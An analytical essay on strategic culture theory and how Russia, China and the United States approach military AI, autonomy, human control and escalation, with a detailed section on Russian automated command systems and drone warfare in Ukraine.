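# Strategic Culture and Military AI: How Russia, China and the United States Approach Autonomy, Human Control and Escalation

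## What is strategic culture, and how could it predict choices about AI?

Strategic culture is the set of widely shared, slowly changing beliefs within a state about what force can do and how to use it. Officers learn these beliefs at staff colleges and leaders draw them from national history, and few ever have to defend them because the people around them share them. American analysts developed the idea in the 1970s, when Soviet nuclear planning puzzled them. Scholars have since written about the strategic cultures of China, India, Israel, Iran and even al-Qaeda, and some now apply the idea to military artificial intelligence (AI).

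Russia, China and the United States are bringing AI into their armed forces. Each has to decide how much to leave to machines, where a person must stay in charge, and how much risk of a wider war to accept. If inherited beliefs shape these decisions, someone who knows the three military traditions should be able to forecast them. In that case, negotiators who assume that all three governments see the problem alike will draft agreements that fail. But the decisions may owe more to who is ahead in the technology, each country's type of government, or current politics. These explanations are hard to tell apart because political scientists have argued for decades about whether claims about strategic culture can be tested.

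### Soviet planners and limited nuclear war

Jack Snyder coined the term "strategic culture" in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Pentagon. The study addressed a problem in American planning for limited nuclear war, in which the United States would use a few weapons against selected targets and keep the rest of its arsenal in reserve. The reserve would serve for intrawar deterrence, the use of threats to restrain an enemy after the fighting has begun. The aim was to control escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the scale or violence of a conflict. The plans could work only if Moscow recognised American restraint and answered with restraint of its own.

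Snyder doubted that Moscow would follow American doctrines of limited conflict. The Soviet Union's history, institutions and politics had given it its own approach to strategy, and the American doctrines clashed with deeply held Soviet beliefs. Soviet decision-makers might therefore ignore the limits on targets and weapons that Americans expected both sides to observe. A year earlier, Strauch (1976) had examined the same danger in *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, focusing on institutions. A limited conflict would bring surprises and ambiguities and would reward flexibility, which Strauch did not consider a Soviet strength. Moscow's collective decisions would probably be steadier and more conservative, while the American response would depend on the president.

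*Strategic Culture* (Kuznar, Heath and Popp, 2023) reprints Snyder's definition of strategic culture as the shared ideas, emotional reflexes and habits of behaviour concerning nuclear strategy that a country's strategists learn by teaching or imitation. The definition applies to a professional community much smaller than the nation. Including behaviour in the definition later caused most of the problems with it.

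The study had three caveats. The evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deeply rooted beliefs could change, though slowly, as technology and other circumstances changed. And doctrine was only one influence on what Soviet leaders would do in a nuclear crisis, since the temptations and constraints of the moment could also affect their choices. All three caveats still apply to AI, where states keep their programmes secret and the technology changes within months.

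Later evidence partly supports Snyder. Warner's *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (1989) found that the Soviets were interested in limiting nuclear use but rejected fighting a highly limited nuclear war. It also found that in a European war they intended to strike any decisive nuclear blow first. Yet Moscow's tight control over the first release of weapons also meant it could observe many kinds of limits if it chose to. Fritz Ermarth further narrowed the contrast with the United States in the Russian chapter of the *Comparative Strategic Cultures Curriculum Project* (2006), a set of country studies for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. He wrote that Soviet planners had made some provision for limited nuclear conflict but, like their American counterparts, had little confidence that the limits would hold.

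By 2006 Ermarth also saw signs that post-Soviet Russia was developing options for small, accurate nuclear strikes, perhaps even a harmless demonstration shot, to make an enemy stop. These options were meant to make up for weak conventional land forces. If Ermarth read the signs correctly, a belief that Snyder considered deep-rooted had changed considerably in under thirty years, partly because relative power had changed.

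### Can anyone separate culture from behaviour?

In *Caveat Emptor* (2023), Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, sorts the research since Snyder into four generations. He has a low opinion of some of them.

The first generation of strategic culture scholars, in the 1970s and 1980s, defined it as modes of thought and action about force that produced a unique set of national beliefs. Their explanations covered everything, which made them impossible to refute, and easily became stereotypes. A second generation, in the 1980s, treated culture as the language in which leaders justify violence against supposed enemies. That may explain how a government wins support for a war, but not why it chose one. The third generation, which included Johnston, arrived in the 1990s and looked for taken-for-granted ideas about the usefulness of force that would lead decision-makers to rank their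 options in a predictable order. It concentrated on grand strategy, the level at which a state matches all its means to its largest aims. Since the 2000s, a fourth generation has added collective identity, operational concepts, small states and non-state groups, and has paid more attention to change. Johnston finds it too eclectic and still too focused on the national level. All four generations are suspicious of theories in which any rational state in the same position would do the same thing.

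The dispute that matters most for AI is between Johnston and Colin Gray (1999), who replied on behalf of the first generation of strategic culture scholars in *Strategic culture as context*. Gray defined culture as the persisting ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and preferred methods of operation of a security community with its own territory and history. He included behaviour in the definition because, in his view, the people who plan and fight wars grew up in a culture and cannot step out of it. He called culture the context of strategy in the sense that it both surrounds behaviour and is woven through it.

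Gray's best example is Britain in the First World War. Britain was a maritime power with a tradition of small armies, but it raised a mass army and fought on the continent from 1914 to 1918. Culture explains why this role felt so alien, why the army fought as it did, and why so many Britons afterwards decided never to repeat it, but not why Britain took it on. Gray concluded that strategic culture helps observers interpret a state's behaviour but is much less useful for predicting what the state will do next.

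Johnston objected that the concept was so broad that it excluded nothing. The first generation had included technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour in culture along with ideas, although each of these could be a separate and even a conflicting explanation. An attack on a neighbour could then be taken as evidence of an aggressive culture, and restraint as evidence of a cautious strand in the same culture. To avoid this circularity, Johnston wanted to identify the ideas first, work out which options they favour, and then test whether they explain behaviour better than a rival theory does. Johnston's study of China under the Ming dynasty found more than one strategic culture, and at least one of them looked more like a set of ideals than a guide to action. A court can fill its documents with principles that its commanders do not follow, and the same could be true of a ministry that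 publishes principles for AI.

Gray conceded that the early writers had sometimes been careless about causes and "perilously tautological", and that it might be sensible to restrict culture to ideas and preferences and call the behaviour "style". But Gray still compared anyone who seeks a falsifiable theory of strategic culture to a doctor who thinks that patients have separable minds and bodies. Johnston's reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), was friendlier than the dispute suggests. Both scholars thought that cultures greatly affect how groups use force and do not simply reflect the distribution of material power.

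*What is the context?* (Poore, 2003) describes another inconsistency that Johnston found in Gray's position. Gray allowed that geography or an enemy's actions could push a state into behaving against its culture. If so, behaviour and culture are separable, and one can ask which of several causes explains what a state did. Poore defended Gray with a stronger claim, that material facts mean nothing until people interpret them, so culture shapes even the effects of geography and enemy action. Poore accepted the circularity this entails. Poore also challenged Johnston, asking how anyone could measure a culture, or test for one without first reducing it to an essence.

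The argument matters for forecasting, because someone who would call any Russian AI policy typically Russian has not predicted which policy Russia will choose. An essay in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026) dismisses the argument as a burning issue for theory builders and of little importance to anyone else. That may be right for a historian who wants to understand a decision already taken.

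Poore's question about measurement has no complete answer, but there is a workable compromise. Kuznar and colleagues compared 22 definitions and settled on one that includes only traditional, repeated patterns of behaviour. If military academies have long taught attrition by mass formations, that teaching is part of the culture, and what the army does in its next war is the behaviour to explain. Christopher Twomey's chapter on China for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency similarly places strategic culture in the minds of political and military elites, so that a researcher can look for it separately from the behaviour it may cause. Researchers studying AI can therefore treat old habits as the cause and decisions about AI as the effect.

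Kuznar and colleagues cite Antulio Echevarria, who argued in 2013 that the concept of strategic culture has "more problems than prospects" and that the field should drop it. Even its supporters make modest claims for it. About two dozen researchers at a Pentagon-funded workshop in 2005 agreed that strategic cultures exist and change slowly, but also that military strength or alliances may override them completely.

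### Two ways to misread an opponent

Johnston used a 2023 lecture to American defence analysts partly to warn against enthusiasm for strategic culture. He defines a strategic culture by its answers to three questions, which are how common conflict is in human affairs, whether one side's gain must be the other's loss, and how well violence works. A culture that scores high on all three is hyper-militarist, and one that scores low on all three is hyper-pacifist. The evidence includes metaphors, such as the Chinese claim to have "peace genes", favourite analogies like Munich or Vietnam, unquestioned maxims, and links between cause and effect that speakers leave unstated. According to NSI's *Caveat Emptor* (2023), a written summary of the lecture, such material can show how militarist a government's thinking is but does not always predict what the government does, because standard procedures,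 domestic opposition, a leader's personality or the adversary's next move can lead it to act differently.

Strategic culture is best known as a way to prevent mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks the way we do. Johnston worries about the opposite mistake, "maximum difference imaging", in which observers stereotype the other side and fail to notice their own stereotypes. Americans often describe the Chinese as masters of deception and long-term planning, and point to the board game Go, as Henry Kissinger did. Chinese writers describe Americans as bent on hegemony and their own nation as peaceful by nature. Johnston thinks US-China relations are especially prone to this mistake.

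A single state can also contain several strategic cultures. Johnston finds elements of three in China. The first is a hyper-militarist outlook fed by Maoist ideas of struggle, Leninist fear of ideological contamination and ethnic stereotypes. The second is a more ordinary power politics, in which states have some common interests and use both force and institutions to defend sovereignty. The third is a liberal view that trade and multilateral bodies will keep conflict in check. The three imply different positions on an AI treaty, so "Chinese culture" cannot predict China's position until someone establishes which outlook the decision-makers hold. Johnston prefers to replace national labels with a description of the type of culture a country's leaders have at a given time. This allows for the possibility, which stereotypes rule out, that the other side's culture is much like one's own.

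### Autonomy, control and the loop

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without further human action, so even a navigation program has some. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human involvement is usually graded by where people stand relative to a "loop" of decision and action. For example, if a ship's gun defends against missiles and an officer must approve each shot, the officer is in the loop. If the gun fires by itself while the officer watches and can interrupt it, the officer is on the loop. If the gun runs with no further human involvement, people are out of the loop.

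Human control is the broader ability to decide on, supervise and stop a use of force, and states disagree about how much it requires. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, with a few seconds for each, is formally in the loop but may control very little. Horowitz (2026) points out that overconfidence in a machine does almost no harm when a calculator is splitting a restaurant bill. It could do great harm when an algorithm trained on too little data is looking for missile launches. Human control might also be limited when soldiers pull every trigger themselves, if an AI directs them. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, contrast "centaur" teams, the common picture of people and machines fighting together, with "minotaur" teams, in which an AI commands or supervises the humans.

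Choices about military AI could lead to nuclear war through escalation. The roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists four risks: machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled fighting, and the loss of pauses in which people could stop the fighting. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear a disarming strike.

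In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook, Farrell and Payne expect culture to shape military AI at the organisational, national and international levels. They see early signs that the United States, Russia and China are developing and using AI differently. Over time, they think, groups of states and scientists, and eventually the whole world, may come to share an understanding of what is appropriate and effective. AI may also change the cultures that adopt it.

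These expectations are sensible but loose, since both national differences and growing agreement among countries would fit them. The early signs also come from the AI programmes themselves. If a scholar infers a Chinese strategic culture from a Chinese paper on AI, then uses that culture to explain Chinese AI policy, the argument is circular. Taking the predictions from traditions that scholars described, or leaders laid down, before modern AI existed avoids this problem.

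### What the older traditions predict

There is plenty of evidence on American strategic culture. Thomas Mahnken's chapter on the United States for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency explains that oceans and weak neighbours gave the country long periods of safety, and that it came to treat war as a breakdown of normal life that it should end quickly and completely. Its armed forces prefer direct attack, heavy firepower and advanced technology. In a survey of about 1,900 American officers in 2000, Mahnken and a colleague found that most expected new technology, doctrine and organisation to make decisive victories easier. They also expected technology to shorten wars and substantially reduce the risk of casualties. Gray had already written of American "machine-mindedness", and Adamski, in *The US Revolution in Military Affairs*, lists an engineering approach to security among the national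 traits. Mahnken reports a different attitude to nuclear weapons, which a strong taboo sets apart from all others.

From this, one would expect the United States to adopt AI early and confidently, especially where a machine can take a soldier's place in danger, and to believe that good engineering can keep escalation in check. The nuclear taboo suggests an exception for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The prediction rests partly on aversion to casualties, but Mahnken doubts that this is a simple American trait, because in the 1990s the United States fought for secondary interests and it made sense not to lose many soldiers over them. The military leadership also seemed to worry about losses more than the public did. In NATO's 1999 air war over Serbia, two of the commander's three measures of success concerned the safety of allied forces.

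In Ermarth's account, the Russian state grew up amid almost constant war, without easily defended borders, and relied on masses of soldiers. Commanders were relatively indifferent to casualties and saw industrial weapons as "mass multipliers", which added to the army's numbers rather than helping fewer soldiers fight better. Political culture centred on who dominates whom, and authority was so centralised that Gray thought it harmed the country. Yet in practice Soviet leaders mostly avoided large risks. Ermarth treats the missiles in Cuba and the invasion of Afghanistan more as miscalculations than as signs of an appetite for risk.

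Russia's strategic culture suggests that it will value AI for fielding large numbers of cheap systems and for tightening command from the centre. It also suggests that saving soldiers will be less of a reason for Russia to adopt AI than for the United States, and that Russian planners will distrust any scheme that depends on both sides observing limits in the middle of a war. How far this tradition still holds is open to dispute. Ermarth was struck that it had survived revolution, industrialisation and nuclear weapons, but thought the Soviet collapse might have discredited parts of it. Krivopalov and colleagues (2024) argue that Russian strategic culture has changed over the past hundred years.

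China's row is the weakest. Twomey found some supposed elements of Chinese strategic culture in the historical record, but doubted that they were unique to China and concluded that the concept remained "underspecified" as a guide to Chinese security policy. Two of Mao Zedong's ideas from 1938 are still definite enough to use: people, not weapons, decide wars, and the Communist Party must command the gun. Johnston adds a maxim that Chinese strategists take for granted, that with enough preparation there will be no catastrophe. Together these ideas predict that China will prepare long and systematically for war using AI, and that it will be reluctant to place a machine above a politically reliable commander. A leadership with the outlook Johnston calls liberal would also look to international institutions, unlike a hyper-militarist one. Mao's second idea reflects one-party rule as much as culture.

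### Three rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation to strategic culture is relative power. In a conference report, Stone, Twomey and Lavoy contrast strategic culture with universal theories such as offensive realism, which holds that great powers seek advantage whatever their history. Applied to AI, such a theory predicts that the leading state will resist limits and that a lagging state will seek limits on the leader. Soviet leaders did something similar, according to Ermarth. They used arms control partly to stop the United States from exploiting its superior technology and wealth, and for that reason accepted limits on missile defence in the mid-1960s, although the idea ran against Russian strategic culture. But a lagging state should also protect the weapons that make up for its weakness from limits, as Ermarth says Russia did with small nuclear weapons.

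Regime type gives two opposite predictions about autocracies, and a theory compatible with both has the same fault Johnston found in the first generation. An autocrat who distrusts his officers may prefer machines because they do not plot against him, but he may also fear a machine that can act without him. Soviet practice suggests a way to choose between these predictions. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the low readiness of Soviet strike forces to a Kremlin that put regime survival first, and Warner found tight central control over nuclear release. An autocracy should therefore welcome automation that monitors subordinates or bypasses them in carrying out orders, and resist automation that could use major force without the leader's approval. The tension between control and automation persists. In the American Foreign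 Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), Larry Wortzel judges that the Chinese army is struggling to balance political control with technological progress. Democracies answer to voters, and Strauch thought the American government more responsive to its population than the Soviet one, so one would expect public rules about human control.

The last rival explanation attributes choices to interests within the state. Organisations have budgets and careers to protect, and politicians think short term. Mahnken writes that combat pilots have run the American air force since its creation, though they make up less than a fifth of it. A service run by pilots has a reason to adopt pilotless aircraft slowly. The Marines put the individual fighter at the centre of war and value technology less than any other service does. In the Soviet Union, Ermarth writes, much of the pressure for enormous forces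 came from the arms industry more than from the military. If such interests decide AI policy, it should differ between services and change when a new government or minister takes office.

The table compares the predictions on the assumption that the United States leads in AI, China is a close challenger and Russia lags behind.

| | Strategic culture | Relative power | Regime type | Organisational or short-term interest |
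|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Adopts AI early to spare soldiers and win fast; trusts engineering to contain escalation; keeps machines away from nuclear release | Rejects binding limits where it leads | Publishes rules on human control and defends them in public | Policy differs by service and changes with the administration |
| Russia | Uses AI for mass and central command; gives less weight to saving soldiers; distrusts mutual limits in wartime | Backs limits on systems it cannot match; protects those that offset its weakness | Automates the supervision of subordinates; keeps major force in the leader's hands | Arms makers and services promote their own projects, whatever doctrine prescribes |
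| China | Prepares long and systematically; ranks reliable people above machines | Favours limits while behind; loses interest as it catches up | Makes the same choices as Russia | Commanders, party officials and arms firms pull policy in different directions |
| Evidence against the explanation | Policy reverses within a few years, or all three states act alike | A state's position outlasts a change in its rank | Russia and China make opposite choices | One policy holds across services and governments |

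Several cells overlap, and the evidence cannot decide between explanations where they predict the same choice. For example, strategic culture and autocracy would explain a Russian system that concentrates command in Moscow equally well. Comparing Russia with China helps, because regime type predicts that the two will resemble each other, while culture predicts that they will differ over mass and the status of people relative to machines. Comparison over time also helps, because a culture that takes decades to change should produce positions that survive an election, a purge or a technical breakthrough.

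Military organisations pose a different difficulty because a service can have a culture as well as interests, and an air force pilot's faith in piloted aircraft may reflect both. Kuznar and colleagues report that Twomey judged the research on military organisations more consistent and better supported by evidence than the research on national cultures. Differences between services therefore count against a single national culture, but they do not rule out the influence of organisational cultures.

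Rivals may also take the same position for different reasons. Horowitz notes that the United States, China, France and Britain have each declared that AI will have no part in their key decisions about nuclear weapons. The American nuclear taboo and the Chinese preference for people over machines could each have led to that declaration, but so could a wish to survive or the kind of common understanding that Farrell and Payne expect to form. Johnston's evidence from Ming China also suggests that a government may publish ideals its forces ignore, so the systems a state builds and the limits it refuses to accept are better evidence than its declarations.

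## What does Russian military thought say about automation and command?

Russian officers study war as a science. Soviet theorists taught that the nature of war, armed struggle for political ends, is fixed and follows objective laws, while its character changes with technology and society. Following Marxist doctrine, they traced these changes to the means of production. They counted three modern military-technical revolutions, based on mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, find that Russian ideas about war still rest on this Soviet science, although its foundations have become distorted.

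If war follows laws, planners can analyse it by calculation. One of their main tools is the correlation of forces, which counts each side's troops and weapons and weights them by quality. Command also becomes a process that engineers can measure and improve. Cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations use feedback to steer themselves, offered a way to describe this process. In its terms, a headquarters receives reports, compares the situation with the plan, issues orders and watches the results.

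Soviet AI research developed within this field. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Russian journal on armaments and economics, date it from 1974, when the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics added an AI section at the suggestion of the academician Germogen Pospelov. They still define AI as a model of human decision-making based on a cybernetic model of information processing. According to Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, the Russian military dictionary similarly defines AI as a complex of cybernetic devices that replace human intellectual activity and provide the foundation for automated control.

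The science of war has a poor recent record of prediction. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, three officers wrote in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff, that military experts agreed large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030. The article, which appears in CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), also quotes the Soviet strategist Alexander Svechin, who wrote in 1926 that each war is a special case with its own logic. If Svechin is right, command will be hard to reduce to an algorithm, and some of Russia's leading writers on AI share his view.

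### Systems that follow rules and systems that learn

An automated command system (ASU in Russian) links headquarters, reconnaissance and weapons in one digital environment. According to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the system continuously collects data, displays the situation on operators' screens and records everything as it happens. It also receives, evaluates and passes on orders, alerts and targeting instructions. It is meant to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it, at every level from the front line to the strategic leadership.

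Puranen and Kukkola describe even the most developed Russian automated command systems as expert systems that follow fixed algorithms and do not learn. When a scout reports a column of enemy vehicles, a rule-based system of this kind puts the column on the map and applies rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "if the target is in range and no friendly troops are near it, propose the battery with the most ammunition". The same report will produce the same proposal tomorrow, even if the last ten proposals failed. A system that learns would adjust after those failures and might propose something no engineer had written down, which makes it more flexible but harder for its designers to predict.

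Russian writers distinguish automation from "intellectualisation", the move from automated systems to AI. Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, makes the fullest case for this distinction. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews his April 2021 article in *Military Thought*, in which he complained that it was fashionable to call anything with a simple control program AI. He argued that a system deserves the name only if it can make decisions under serious uncertainty, from incomplete and mixed information, and can improve its own software.

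Burenok expected engineers to automate weapons sooner than command, because a weapon has a narrow task. A commander works with incomplete information, and situations in war do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them. For the time being, automation could only prepare information for the commander's decisions. He also warned that a designer who lets a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is taking "a very risky path".

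Officials have used the term "AI" less carefully. Vasily Yelistratov, who ran the defence ministry's AI directorate, told the state news agency TASS that AI was present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones (*Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army*, 2022). Burenok objected to this usage, which also makes Russian claims about AI hard to compare with anyone else's, since automatic functions in Russian weapons go back to Soviet designs such as the Granit anti-ship missile and the Perimeter nuclear command system. TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (December 2022) reported that President Vladimir Putin wanted AI at all levels of military decision-making and thought the most effective weapons were those that work quickly and almost automatically.

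Other Russian military researchers doubt that a machine could ever replace a commander. According to the summary of their reasoning in *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023), a neural network's solutions stay within its training examples, which are limited by what experts know and what the manuals contain. They argue that the network would miss the inventive, high-risk moves that people make under stress, and that a commander draws on a lifetime of experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Buravlev and Vetoshkin add a moral objection, writing that AI has no soul and cannot have one, and that because it derives from human intelligence, it cannot surpass it.

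The last argument is weak, since chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them. The objection about examples is more serious, but it applies mainly to systems that copy experts. A system that trains by fighting simulated battles against itself can find moves no expert would teach, though its moves are only as good as the simulation. Better machines could therefore remove the technical objections in the Russian case for the human commander, but not the moral ones.

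Russian opinion is also divided. Bendett quotes the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon research agency DARPA. He argued in 2020 that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Some Russian experts believe their military intends to move entirely from human to machine decision-making, though the Defense Ministry says publicly that the commander decides.

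### What the military journals assume about AI

Puranen and Kukkola made the most systematic study of these debates, aiming to identify the Russian and Chinese "paradigms of warfare", meaning shared beliefs about what war is like and which technologies win it. They adapted the term from Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists share a framework until anomalies lead them to abandon it. In their version, wars test the framework as experiments do in science.

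For Russia, the researchers searched a commercial database of military and security periodicals for articles published between 1 January 2014 and 14 October 2024. They added foreign policy journals, and used leaders' statements, laws, strategic documents and news reports as context. They coded each reference to an AI technology, grouped the codes into themes, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions". The table lists the seven they found, with the older idea each extends.

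| Core assumption | What Russian authors expect | Older idea |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectualised command | AI gives commanders a faster and more reliable picture and improves planning | Automated command systems |
| Robotised warfare | Robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space take over combat, reconnaissance and support | Soviet automatic weapons |
| Asymmetry | A small investment in AI cancels out an enemy's costly strengths | The cheap, indirect answer to Western technology |
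| Information superiority | The side that sees, decides and manipulates better wins, perhaps before fighting starts | Russian theories of information war |
| A leap in military power | AI changes the quality of weapons and command | Military-technical revolutions |
| Effects on strategic stability | AI could help an enemy to disarm Russia, and could help Russia to deter one | Nuclear deterrence |
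| Technological sovereignty | A great power must control its own AI and information space | Great-power independence |

The boldest Russian claim about a leap in military power is that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. Puranen and Kukkola trace this range to articles by the head of the General Staff Academy and by three writers on strike aircraft, and they report no test behind it. The choice of multiplier can greatly change a correlation of forces. If ten of a force's 100 identical guns have AI, the force counts as 140 guns with a multiplier of five and 240 with a multiplier of fifteen. A planner who trusts this arithmetic could conclude that Russia is far ahead or dangerously behind because of a multiplier that nobody has measured.

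Writers in the journals are more cautious about robots. They expect the most advanced machines to choose targets, act on them independently and work in swarms, but think that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop. Puranen and Kukkola cite articles from 2021 and 2023 for this estimate, so the robots would arrive between 2031 and 2038. Those articles appeared before most of the drone war in Ukraine, so the estimate may already be out of date.

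The Russian debate differs from the Chinese one in two ways. Russian authors give AI a supporting role in command and seldom endorse merging human and machine judgement. They also see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity. They worry about strikes that could destroy Russia's leadership or nuclear forces, manipulation of Russian society, and losing sovereignty by falling behind. Zysk, whose evidence includes official strategies and speeches, finds more hope. In her account, Russian leaders hope AI will narrow the gap with the West but fear it will widen the gap, and they consider AI necessary for both reasons.

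Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's optimism may come from its position as a rising power. If so, Russia's anxiety may come from its weaker position, and relative power would explain the contrast at least as well as culture does. They also find that both countries measure themselves against the United States and would probably revise their ideas if American ideas changed. Because Russian and Chinese thinking depends so much on American plans, it is a poor basis for long-range prediction.

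The study has other limits. Puranen and Kukkola do not count how many authors hold each assumption, so a reader cannot tell a consensus from a vocal minority. Their source for the claim that AI will shorten wars is a 2001 book, which falls outside the period they study. They acknowledge that the journals do not fully match what the ministry prepares for. While theorists wrote about wars won by information, the armed forces kept developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

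The assumptions come from texts about AI, so using them to explain Russian AI policy would be circular. They partly match older accounts of Russian strategic culture. The emphasis on command and on doing more with less money fits those accounts, but Russian authors also value robots for reducing casualties, a motive the accounts would lead one to expect more from Americans.

### The concept that nobody outside has read

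In July 2022 Russia adopted a concept on how its armed forces should develop and use weapons that contain AI. Zysk notes that the document appears to be classified, though it ought to be the best evidence of official doctrine. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Russia gives the concept's title and year in a passage on how its armed forces comply with the laws of war, but says nothing about its contents.

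Two second-hand descriptions do not establish what a Russian officer may delegate to a machine. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from a centre at West Point, the American military academy, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability for AI-enabled systems but does not quote it. Bendett mentions a ministry document of March 2023 that enshrines human control over many military uses of AI, and calls it the only official public document on the subject.

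The 2025 submission says more about human control. It holds the official who assigns a system its mission and orders its use responsible for the result, and says an operator should be able to change how the system works or switch it off. But it also allows "the upper-level control system" to do this, without requiring a person to run that system. Read literally, this could let one machine supervise another. That would fit a tradition that treats each weapon as part of a larger command system, although the phrase may simply mean a higher headquarters.

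The submission also lists ways to exercise control without an operator watching each attack. A state can limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use, test the system in realistic conditions, and train its users. Quality control in the factory also counts. The Russian Federation (2026) repeated in June that states decide the forms of control for themselves and need not rely only on direct control. An officer could meet these terms while in the loop, on the loop or, for a limited mission, out of the loop.

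Russia also defines autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2024 paper, it limited the term to fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that operate without any involvement of an operator. Many attack drones are loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target and then destroy themselves by hitting it. If Russia counts these as ordnance, even one that chose its own target would fall outside the definition.

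### Command reform in wartime

Russian leaders kept calling for AI in command after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2023 the defence ministry's AI department met industry, research and military bodies to discuss a domestic decision-support system for use in armed conflict, according to iis.ru (2023). Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that a ten-year defence plan had its own section on AI. The new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, listed an AI-based management system among four conditions for success in modern war, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024).

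In the CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar traces what happened to these ambitions, using Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups of engineers and volunteers who support the war. The channels show how software changes from month to month, but developers have reason to advertise their successes. Bondar also found little public information on how much AI the command systems actually contain.

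Russia's defence ministry began building a comprehensive automated command system in the early 2000s, starting with standards for terms, architecture and data. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, as the common platform. A tactical system was reportedly used in the 2016 Kavkaz exercise and had entered production by 2018. In the field, it had unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and weak resistance to jamming.

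Bondar blames the failure more on organisation than on technology. The ministry relied on Soviet-era state institutes that were good at building missiles but bad at building software. The institutes still gathered requirements through paper questionnaires, and responsibility for data was split among several bodies. In early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that the armed forces had no complete system for managing drones, and estimated that they were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. According to a deputy head of the drone forces, drones by then carried out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions.

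Soldiers had meanwhile found their own tools. They planned routes and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until a version containing spyware began to circulate in early 2025. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after Russia banned it in 2024. Civilian engineers and volunteers then wrote replacements, which the armed forces adopted once they worked.

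The best documented of these is a pair of programs called Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"). A drone pilot using Glaz puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate with Groza on a tablet. Groza calculates range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables, and an officer passes the mission to the guns. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact point and Groza corrects the aim. Bondar reports that the programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

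Little of this requires AI in Burenok's sense. The firing tables are fixed, and people choose the target and transmit the fire mission. Glaz and Groza use rules to do on a small scale what the comprehensive system was supposed to do everywhere.

Learning systems need data, which the ministry began to collect systematically only in 2025. Yelistratov had already claimed in August 2022 that combat in Ukraine was providing feedback for smarter weapons, according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). But Belousov apparently did not order a single database of the losses that drones inflict until mid-2025. Staff showed him a working version that August, in a video that Bondar thinks was probably partly propaganda. The software gathers drone footage and operators' reports, and links each video to the pilot's personal number. This lets instructors see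 whether a pilot is improving, makes it harder for pilots to invent hits, and gives engineers material for training AI models.

Russian assessments reported by Bondar show uneven progress with AI. On the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for proven use, image and signal recognition is rated 6 to 9 and text analysis 1 to 3. The low rating for text analysis matters for command because officers spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. The planned AI component of the command system would forecast the speed and depth of an advance and the likely losses, then propose courses of action from which the commander would choose.

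### How autonomous are Russian drones?

Russian drones have limited autonomy in the documented cases. Bondar describes a force that relies on human control and uses computer vision to recognise targets and guide loitering munitions, including in the last stretch of flight. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that has locked on to a vehicle can finish the attack without its pilot. The Lieber Institute also finds that machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, while people still make the final decisions to attack. Neither source documents a Russian drone that searched for, selected and attacked a target without any human decision, though secrecy and battlefield confusion could hide such a case.

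Russian units can also avoid jamming without using autonomy. Some small attack drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The pilot keeps real-time control until impact, which is more than most proposals for human control would demand. But human control does not guarantee restraint. The Lieber Institute describes Russian pilots using such drones to hunt civilians. It reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and that casualties from them rose by 120 per cent in a year.

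### War, sanctions or tradition?

Battlefield need explains the timing and direction of most of these changes. For two decades the ministry pursued a complete, centralised system, in keeping with the tradition, and it shifted its effort to narrow tools only after the war exposed the gap. Investment went to image recognition, where a better program means more hits within weeks. Ukraine, under similar pressure, also turned to civilian developers and commercial software. Ukrainian officers inherited some of the same Soviet teaching, so a common tradition could also explain the resemblance. In Russia, however, the successful tools came largely from volunteers who had not trained at a staff college.

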